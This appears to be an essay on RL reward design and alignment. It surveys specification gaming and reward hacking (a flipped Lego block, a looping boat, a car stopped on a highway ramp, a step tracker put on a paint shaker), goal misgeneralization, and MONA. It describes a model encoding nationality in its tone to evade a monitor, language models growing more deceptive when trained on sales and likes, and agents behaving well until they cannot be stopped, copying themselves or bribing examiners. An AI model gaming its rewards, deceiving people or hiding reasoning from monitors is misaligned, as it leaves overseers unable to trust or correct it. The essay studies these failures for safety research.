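Suppose both matching policies are optimal, with value V*. Then the values of the two mixed policies must also add up to 2V*, and since neither can exceed V*, both equal V*. Any reward that makes the matching policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too. The designer can't make both matching policies even slightly better than both mixed ones, because the two pairs of values have the same sum.

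Abel and colleagues show that the task stays inexpressible for every choice of transitions and every discount factor, so letting the buttons control the agent's movements would not help. If both colors are optimal in the left room, each remains optimal whichever optimal action the agent takes in the right room, so a Markov reward cannot link the two choices.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues studied small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward could single out each set. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies in a set became less alike. They also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on a standard grid world where the agent slips sideways 35 percent of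 the time and has to reach a flag without falling into a fire. With the algorithm's reward, the agent quickly learned one of the very cautious policies they had specified. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it came close to learning one but did not fully succeed.

The button task can be expressed as a reward if the state includes the last color pressed. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for each press that repeats that color, and the agent will stick with whatever color it starts with. The reward still depends only on the latest step, but the state now contains some history. Any useful agent will have a memory, so inexpressible tasks of this sort are a problem more for one way of writing rewards than for rewards in general.

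Memory does not solve another of their examples, in which the designer cares about what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state collect the same rewards. Suppose, for example, that an AI would copy itself out of the lab if someone left a connection open, but nobody ever does. Its record is the same as a trustworthy AI's. Byrnes, in the companion piece *Reward Function Design*, counts such an AI as scheming even if it never gets the chance to escape.

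### Goals that fit a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for a reward to capture it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal exactly when these preferences meet five conditions:

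- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if an apple beats a banana, then a coin toss for an apple or chocolate beats the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if an apple beats a banana and a banana beats chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
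- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step t to two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, whatever the futures are.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that a utility function u can score every history. The fifth makes it possible to split that score into steps:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

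Here t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h. This is the same relation that the return obeys in RL, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

The fifth condition allows a first step to shrink the gap between two futures, but not to reverse which one is better. The button task breaks this condition because the better button in the right room is whichever one was pressed in the left room.

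A goal that meets only the first four conditions can still have a reward, provided that the reward can depend on the whole history. When step t follows history h, the designer pays the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. The same method can make an agent cautious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. An ordinary RL agent takes the gamble, which is worth 5.5 on average. They prove that, at commonly used discount factors, no other Markov reward can both preserve the original ranking of all possible histories and make the agent cautious. But if the agent keeps a running total of its reward and the designer instead rewards increases in the square root of that total, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66,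 so the agent takes the certain reward.

A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposes building a safety scheme on this kind of caution, using an exponential formula instead of a square root. A sufficiently cautious AI would prefer a modest guaranteed payment for honest work to a risky attempt at seizing power. The formula is easy to write down, but the scheme works only if training gives the AI values that are cautious in the same way, so it relies on premise 2.

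Completeness is harder to get around. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Someone may have no view on how much mercy makes up for a given injustice, which is different from thinking the two equal, but a reward function has to assign a number anyway. An agent that must act has to make some trade-off, but it could sometimes hand the decision to a person, and a single number doesn't show when it should.

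### Several goals at once

Even when people can compare their goals, they may not want to add them up. Suppose a designer scores three policies for an assistant on safety and helpfulness, and gives safety a weight w between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Safety | Helpfulness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Obey every request | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Use judgment | 4 | 4 | 4 |

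For any w, one of the extreme policies scores at least 5, so the assistant that uses judgment never scores highest. A designer who ranked these three policies by their worse score would choose that assistant. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes ranking by the worst score, giving one goal strict priority, and maximizing one goal while keeping another above a threshold.

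Scoring by averages also causes trouble here. An assistant that tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to refuse everything or obey everything would average 5 on both scores. It would outscore an assistant that used judgment, even though it would be useless or reckless on any given day. To rule it out, the designer has to score each day separately as well as the average.

Some of the excluded goals are also less sensible than they look, so it is no great loss if a reward function can't express them. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an expected total can violate independence. For example, a delivery company might want as much profit as possible while expecting at most one accident a year. Plan A brings in $1 million with no accidents and plan B brings in $3 million with two, so the company chooses A. But if a coin flip will determine whether the company operates this year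 or closes, plan B's expected accidents fall to one, which is within the limit. Its expected profit is still three times that of plan A, so the company switches to B. If the flip then comes up in favor of operating, the company has to carry out a plan that it had rejected as too dangerous.

Skalse and Abate's results also depend on requiring a complete ranking of policies. If a designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in a given state, a suitable Markov reward always exists. It can give 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. They reject this standard because RL rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. They are right to do so, at least where safety is concerned, because a reward should rank harmless mistakes above disastrous ones. A designer who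 already knew the right action in every state would also have little reason to use RL.

Using several rewards avoids many of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a set of rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the two rooms, one reward could be the number of red presses on the left minus the number on the right, and another could be the reverse. Without discounting, only the matching policies keep both totals at or above zero.

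Vamplew and colleagues also want designers to keep rewards separate for safety. An agent that learns about each goal separately can adjust as soon as its user's priorities change. The fitness assistant had to unlearn its preference for night walks after the weight on sleep increased, whereas an agent with separate estimates for sleep and steps could have combined them differently. Such an agent could also explain which goal it had sacrificed and ask for help with an unfamiliar trade-off. In their example, a factory system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production until a parrot gets loose on the factory floor.

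These are advantages, but the designers still have to choose the goals and decide how to trade them off. If they forget about animals, the system has no separate score for the parrot.

### Designing a reward and designing a motivation

The theorems about expressivity all assume that someone has already made the goal precise. Bowling and colleagues show how to turn a utility function into a reward, but nobody has a utility function for a goal such as kindness.

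In a reply to a commenter on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguishes designing a reward from designing a motivation. A reward has to be executable code, whereas a motivation is a description of what the agent should want, usually in ordinary language. He says that even when the description includes mathematics, it tends not to specify which variables in a learned world model stand for a human being or a shutdown switch.

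His own sketch of a paperclip-making AI that remains open to correction is an example of motivation design. The AI would judge each plan by how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", and pick a plan that fits both well. The word "remain" matters because an AI that cared only about humans ending up in control could seize power now and hand it back later. Bowling and colleagues define goals over whole histories, so their theory can express this difference. But the sketch has no code for telling whether humans are in control, just as LeCun's proposal that a robot should find human pain unpleasant has no code for detecting that pain.

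One response is to translate the motivation into code and use the result as the reward. Byrnes objects that the agent might still learn to value something else, and that if designers had perfect code for the motivation, they could put it straight into the planner and dispense with RL. The second objection applies only to code that can evaluate a plan in advance. Code that reads a heart-rate monitor can only evaluate the result, so RL would still be needed to learn which plans lead to good readings.

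Premise 1 is therefore true of most coherent goals, provided the reward can depend on memory. But it adds very little support for the strong version of the claim, because a proof that a suitable reward exists doesn't show how to write it. That difficulty falls under premise 3.

### What else shapes an agent's aims

Byrnes's reversed Othello player shows that changing the reward can change everything an agent learns. But agents with the same reward can also learn different things in different environments. AlphaZero had the same reward in chess and Go, and Silver and colleagues note that it developed different abilities in each because the environments differed. Byrnes's definition of the alignment problem includes the choice of training environments as well as what code to write, so he does not fully accept premise 5.

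Whether a reward expresses an instruction also depends on the environment. Suppose the instruction is "always be able to return to where you started." A designer who knows the building can penalize the agent for entering any place it could not get back from, but those penalties will be wrong in a building where different doors lock behind it. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward can express an instruction of this kind in every environment. Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks defined as sets of acceptable policies. Such a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

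Silver plans to train agents in simulation, but a reward that specifies the right task there may specify a different one outside it. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that learns to feel compassion for other AIs but is indifferent to humans.

The reward does determine almost everything in one special case. As Byrnes explains in reply to another comment, most RL algorithms will end up maximizing reward, whatever the agent started with, if they have unlimited time in a finite environment and explore all of it. But Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that no real agent is ever in that position. In unfamiliar situations, such as the unopened side door in the corridor, an agent's choices depend on how its network extrapolates. That depends on the network's structure, its initial settings and the experiences the agent happens to have had.

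Other design choices matter even in familiar situations. An agent with γ = 0.9 will take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 10 in fifty steps, while an agent with γ = 0.99 will wait for the 10. Both have the same reward function, but the second will work toward a distant goal, and long plans offer more opportunities for scheming. The type of planner can matter as much, since LeCun's planner might reject the side door that an actor-critic agent would open.

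For today's language models, pretraining is the most obvious exception to premise 5. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that pretraining supplies a range of potential behavior and RL selects from it, so alignment comes mostly from RL. Byrnes attributes more of it to pretraining. On either view, the reward acts on behavior that it did not create. If raters reward a pretrained model for a helpful answer, which a network with random weights would not produce, they also reinforce the manners and assumptions that came with the answer from human text.

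Byrnes contrasted the short time a person needs to learn to drive with the years and billions of dollars companies have spent on self-driving cars. Another commenter replied that the person benefits from an evolved visual system, years of everyday experience, and roads redesigned for human drivers over more than a century. The quality of the brain's reward function probably explains little of the gap.

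Premise 5 is therefore false for language models and closer to true for experience-driven agents. Without human text to imitate, such an agent would have to get any decency from its reward, its environment and the way it learns. Silver's company could control all three in its simulations, whereas the designers of Sutton's agents could choose the reward but not the people the agents meet.

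## When the reward measures the wrong thing

Premise 3 requires designers to find the right reward function. They usually find a proxy, something they can measure that tends to go along with what they want. An agent that maximizes the proxy can then earn a high reward without doing what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) takes this case from a collection of about 60, and defines the term as behavior that fulfills an objective as written but doesn't achieve the outcome its designer intended. Many researchers call it reward hacking.

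The flipped block was a success as a test of the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played against the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Both agents found an unexpected way to score, but the rules of Go define winning exactly, so an unexpected way to win still counts. A poor learner may do roughly what the designer meant because it misses a loophole in its reward. Better learners are more likely to find such loopholes, so reward functions have to become more exact as algorithms improve.

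### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. They compare policies by their expected return J, once under the true reward and once under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

When an agent switches from policy π to policy π′, its proxy return rises but the true return, which its designer cares about, falls. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is safe, because raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

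In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values those two rooms at 2. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Any plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so the owner is no worse off even if the kitchen stays dirty.

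But that holds only if the robot always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. The proxy now ranks the attic policy higher, even though the kitchen policy is worth more to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose from all possible policies, including random ones, a proxy reward is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score, which teaches the agent nothing.

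The simplest version of the proof starts with a safe proxy that does not score all policies alike. Some policy is then best by both rewards, and some policy is worst by both. An agent can mix the two by tossing a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Under either reward, every other policy is exactly as good as one of these mixtures. Suppose a certain policy is as good as the mixture with λ = 0.6 under the true reward, but as good as the one with λ = 0.8 under the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.7 is then better than that policy by the true reward and worse by the proxy, so the proxy isn't safe. A safe proxy must therefore match every policy to the same mixture as the true reward does, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

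A harder argument extends the result to agents that make a new choice at each step, and to the case where we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. Safe proxies that differ from the true reward exist if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, as the cleaning robot did before it could toss coins. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a designer who can't write down the true reward can't check whether a given proxy is safe.

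Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is very strict. A single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no agent would ever encounter it. For example, a reward for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes won't find a solution. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition based on an existing policy, such as the way people typically drive. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it scores lower on the true reward than the existing policy. How often this happens is an empirical question, so the theorem doesn't refute premise 3. But the theorem does mean we can't assume a reward for a narrow task is safe just because it only leaves out other things people care about.

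### A step counter and a paint shaker

Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards are proxies too. Suppose the fitness assistant's reward is still hours of sleep plus thousands of steps, and it reads the steps from a tracker on the user's wrist. Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that the agent could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. Suppose the tracker then records 120 steps a minute for ten hours a day.

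| | Sleep (hours) | Steps walked (thousands) | Steps recorded (thousands) | Reward as written | Reward as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 8 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Honest coaching | 8 | 9 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 8 | 5 | 72 | 80 | 13 |

The reward as written ranks the shaker far above honest coaching, while the reward as intended ranks it below. Quadrupling the weight on sleep, which stopped the night walks, does not help here, since honest coaching would score 41 and the shaker 104. Sleep is the same in both rows, so the shaker scores higher for any positive weight on steps, and with a weight of zero the agent has no reason to encourage walking. If the designer stops counting steps at 10,000 a day, the shaker still scores higher, by 18 to 17.

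A heart-rate monitor would expose this trick, because a user who sits still all day has a resting pulse. The more measurements a reward combines, the harder it is to fake them all. But some of Byrnes's other cases involve no faking. An agent could force its user to do endless cardio on pain of death and stop them from switching the agent off. It could also use drugs to secure eight hours of sleep. The measurements of heart rate, steps and sleep would all be accurate. The reward fails in these cases because it leaves out other things that matter, such as the user's freedom.

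The Spanish-tutoring agent has five years to raise an exam result. It could copy itself and send the copies out to earn or steal money, in case money is useful later. With enough money, it could hire the best tutors or bribe the examiners. If the reward also depends on the user's reported satisfaction, the agent can instead manipulate the user into reporting more of it.

Byrnes pictures Silver and Sutton's reward network as a device for choosing weights on perhaps a hundred such measurements. He argues that if every possible setting leads to a dangerous agent, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. He hasn't proved that every setting is dangerous, but he has offered to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build the agents, which seems fair given what they hope the agents will be able to do. But the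 planned agents are much more capable than any that researchers had tested when he wrote, and the experimental evidence comes from weaker ones.

### Boats, cars and highways

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

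Among other remedies, OpenAI suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. Pretraining has given language models something similar, but Silver and Sutton want agents that do without it.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards that researchers had written specifically for their task, unlike a video game's score, which someone else designed. They reviewed 19 papers on RL for self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and could calculate total rewards for nine of them. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

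They then asked how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. In the simplest case, a reward function gives 1 per kilometer and subtracts C for each collision. Driving then pays as long as the car covers more than C kilometers between collisions. With a penalty of 100, a car that crashes every 101 kilometers outscores one that stays at home. To insist on a million kilometers between crashes, the designer needs a penalty of a million. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American teenager of 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often, by a rough estimate of such a teenager's record. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

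Small penalties have a practical purpose. An agent that is still learning crashes often, and if each crash carries a penalty of a million, the agent may correctly learn that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves.

Knox and colleagues also asked the researchers how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that answered had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent drove acceptably. This catches obvious loopholes, but it fits the reward to the agent used for tuning. They suspect that teams then train their final agent for longer, which would make it a more skillful driver than any the reward was tested on. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers were still paying too little attention to reward design.

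In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when the agent improves and the reward stays the same. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy. The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored worse on the true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt.

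In one traffic case, the agent controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was to keep everyone's journey short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. The cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

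Two of the five failures are open to dispute. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both hospital admissions and the average level of restrictions low. It lost points because the true reward included political cost. The larger insulin agent reduced its patient's risk further, and counts as a failure only because the true reward included money. The three clear cases all come from the traffic simulator, and in Riverraid the larger agents mostly did better on both the proxy and the true reward. Pan and colleagues chose their proxies to study failure, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

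The abruptness is more worrying than the number of cases, because designers who test ever larger agents may see the true reward hold steady right up to the size at which it collapses. A good correlation between proxy and true reward offers no protection either, since the correlation was positive in most cases of gaming. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each detector they reported did little better than chance on at least one task.

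### Sales, votes and likes

Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes sales and likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on signals of this kind. The models were told to stay truthful. They wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, commented on both and chose one. The model then trained on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. A larger model then checked the results for false claims.

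These are the figures for the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's.

| Task | Model | Win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
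| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. After training, one model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior increased in both models.

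The effects are smaller than they sound in the abstract. Its most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training runs. The link between lying and winning is also not very strong. After training, Qwen's sales pitches contained more false claims but sold hardly any better, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

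One could object that a simulated audience has the tastes of a language model. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by asking real people to choose, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Silver and Sutton might object that the audience never used the products, so its choices resemble the prejudgment they criticize. Counting returned goods in the reward would probably help with products like watch cases, since a seller would gain less from making up a claim about silicone. But voters have no equivalent of returning a product, and the readers of a post may never learn the real death toll. The company that runs the agent also already gets the consequence it wants when someone buys the product, votes for the candidate or likes the post.

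### Whether developers must solve this anyway

An agent that games its reward is often useless, which has given some people hope about alignment. A commenter on Byrnes's essay leaned toward thinking that developers will have to solve most of specification gaming before they can build extremely capable systems. If so, they would get much of alignment as a by-product.

This argument has some merit. A coding agent that passes its tests by rewriting them is useless to a programmer who wanted working code, and the programmer will complain. Byrnes himself expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model trained heavily with RL, without new ideas. They can train a model not to lie flagrantly much as they train it to get math problems right.

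But the incentive applies only to gaming that customers notice and mind. El and Zou point out that the public suffers most of the harm from deceptive advertising and disinformation, while the company keeps the extra sales. A developer could fix everything its customers complain about and still leave that kind of gaming in place, or even select for it.

Byrnes has another reason to doubt that the fixes will keep working. Developers now train an agent, see what it does, and, if they don't like it, switch it off and change the reward or the environment. An agent that plans well enough will treat this as another obstacle and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until it can no longer be stopped. On this view, developers could keep making more capable and profitable agents for years without solving the problem, and the method would then fail when the stakes were highest. The hope is therefore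 reasonable for agents that developers can still correct, but it stops being reasonable at about the level of ability where Byrnes's bribed examiners become a practical possibility.

### Limiting how far ahead reward reaches

Most of those plans take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that stops an agent from learning such plans even if nobody can recognize them as bad. Like Silver, they worked at Google DeepMind.

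Ordinary RL trains an agent to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + γV(s′)

MONA removes the second term, the value of the next state, and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the long run. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the outcome.

Suppose the fitness assistant orders a paint shaker on Monday and attaches the tracker to it on Tuesday. Under ordinary RL, Tuesday's reward raises the value of owning a shaker, and that value spreads back to Monday's order, as it did through the three rooms of the corridor. Under MONA, the order's reward depends only on the overseer's opinion of it, and an overseer who sees no connection between paint shakers and fitness will give it no credit. The overseer doesn't have to guess what the agent is planning. However, if there is already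 a shaker in the house, attaching the tracker takes a single step and is rewarded immediately, so MONA does nothing to prevent it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

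In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one, then used that tone to make its decision. It scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality and almost never triggered the monitor. The model trained with MONA got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

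The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode was supposed to end when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

All three settings are artificial. The programming model had instructions to act like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In one run of the loan experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid nationality in the tone. It probably had a habit of not mentioning nationality before this training, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that monitors teach models to hide things. Still, the comparison between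 the two methods was fair because both received the same rewards and differed only in how far back those rewards could affect earlier actions.

Another result from the loan task matters a good deal for grounded rewards. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on outcomes by passing each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and using the quality of its decision as the score. The model went back to hiding nationality in its wording. MONA works only if the approval depends on whether a step looks sensible in advance, which Silver and Sutton call human prejudgment and want to eliminate.

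Byrnes considers MONA too limiting. He notes that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, while colleagues at their company were working on a way to prevent them. He thinks the same strategies that make AI more capable also make it less safe. He regretfully agrees with Silver and Sutton that truly general AI probably needs long-term goals of its own.

Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. They say that something like move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand, and they don't recommend the method for current systems. But a MONA agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer can see the point of each step. Judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so such an agent could do better than its overseer. Designers can also adjust the horizon. In the grid, agents that looked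 a few steps ahead still used one box, and only a longer horizon led them to block the camera. However, a designer would need to know in advance at what length the horizon becomes dangerous, and nobody knows that outside a toy grid.

MONA would severely limit the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. Their health assistant needs a discount factor very close to 1 to learn from results that arrive a year later, and MONA in effect sets that factor to 0. The assistant could still follow a doctor's idea of a good year-long program, but it could not discover from its patients' results that the doctor was wrong. MONA also controls only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model that has acquired goals in some other way might still carry out a scheme that its training did not reward.

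## What a trained agent comes to want

The warning from Farquhar and colleagues concerns premise 2, that training makes an agent want whatever earns reward. If this premise is false, even a perfect reward function would not be enough to align the agent. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that many people took the premise for granted, and that a trained agent need not care about reward at all.

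### Reward as a shaper of habits

Turner's argument starts with what a reward does during training. The simplest methods that train a policy directly make this update after an action:

θ ← θ + αGₜ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, and ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to change them to make the chosen action more probable. The return Gₜ multiplies this direction to set the size of the change, but the policy doesn't receive Gₜ as an input. The update strengthens whatever the network was computing when it chose the action, which may have had nothing to do with reward.

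Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it drops trash into a bin. The rewards strengthen what the network is doing at those moments, which is recognizing trash and steering an arm. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does. But by then its habits are all about trash, and Turner sees no reason why it should start to want the button pressed.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favors going to red objects as much as it favors tidying up. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

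The guarantee that RL eventually maximizes reward applies only to agents that explore everything. Turner points out that if it applied to people, the value of a very rewarding drug on the far side of the world would spread back through every place on the way, as in the corridor, until everyone set out to get it. Real people never try most drugs, and a robot that tried every action once would soon wreck itself.

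The argument shows that reward need not become an agent's goal, so premise 2 is not guaranteed. But a designer can't use the argument to predict what the goal will be instead.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the team then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

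The reward function was correct throughout, but these agents scored low because they were skillfully pursuing a different goal. The boat, by contrast, was circling its lagoon to earn points.

A score alone can suggest that an agent has partly learned the intended goal when it hasn't. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, but a program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it 55.50 percent of the time just by running into it. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

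The failure was easy to fix in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. The failure was harder to fix in mazes, where an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the cheese was spread over quite a large area during training.

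These fixes worked because the researchers knew which two things to separate. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training had not established whether color or shape mattered, and a designer might not have thought to separate the two.

An agent can also come to value something that was useful only as a means to reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the agents were then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were now useless. The corridor agent likewise valued rooms A and B because they had led to reward. An agent in the real world could come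 to value money and influence in the same way.

Different parts of a trained agent may even learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had both an actor and a critic, and the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not the coin was visible. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, the researchers made it passable. The agents ran straight through it in all 114 trials, leaving the positions their critic valued most. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right. A designer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior.

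### The drug that people refuse to try

The CoinRun experiment tested agents that had stopped learning. If they had continued to train on the altered levels, missed coins would have lowered their return, and they could have learned to collect them. An agent that never stops learning gets a correction as soon as it does something new. For this reason, Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that researchers who work on language models overrate goal misgeneralization.

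He makes two exceptions. One is an action that nobody can undo, such as creating another AI. The other is what he calls deliberate incomplete exploration, in which an agent avoids a situation because it doesn't want the experience to change its values.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. He describes this as a conflict in which the brain's reward function would rate the drug as good, but the learned value function rates it as bad and determines what the person does. Some people go further and change the reward. An opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect, and an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

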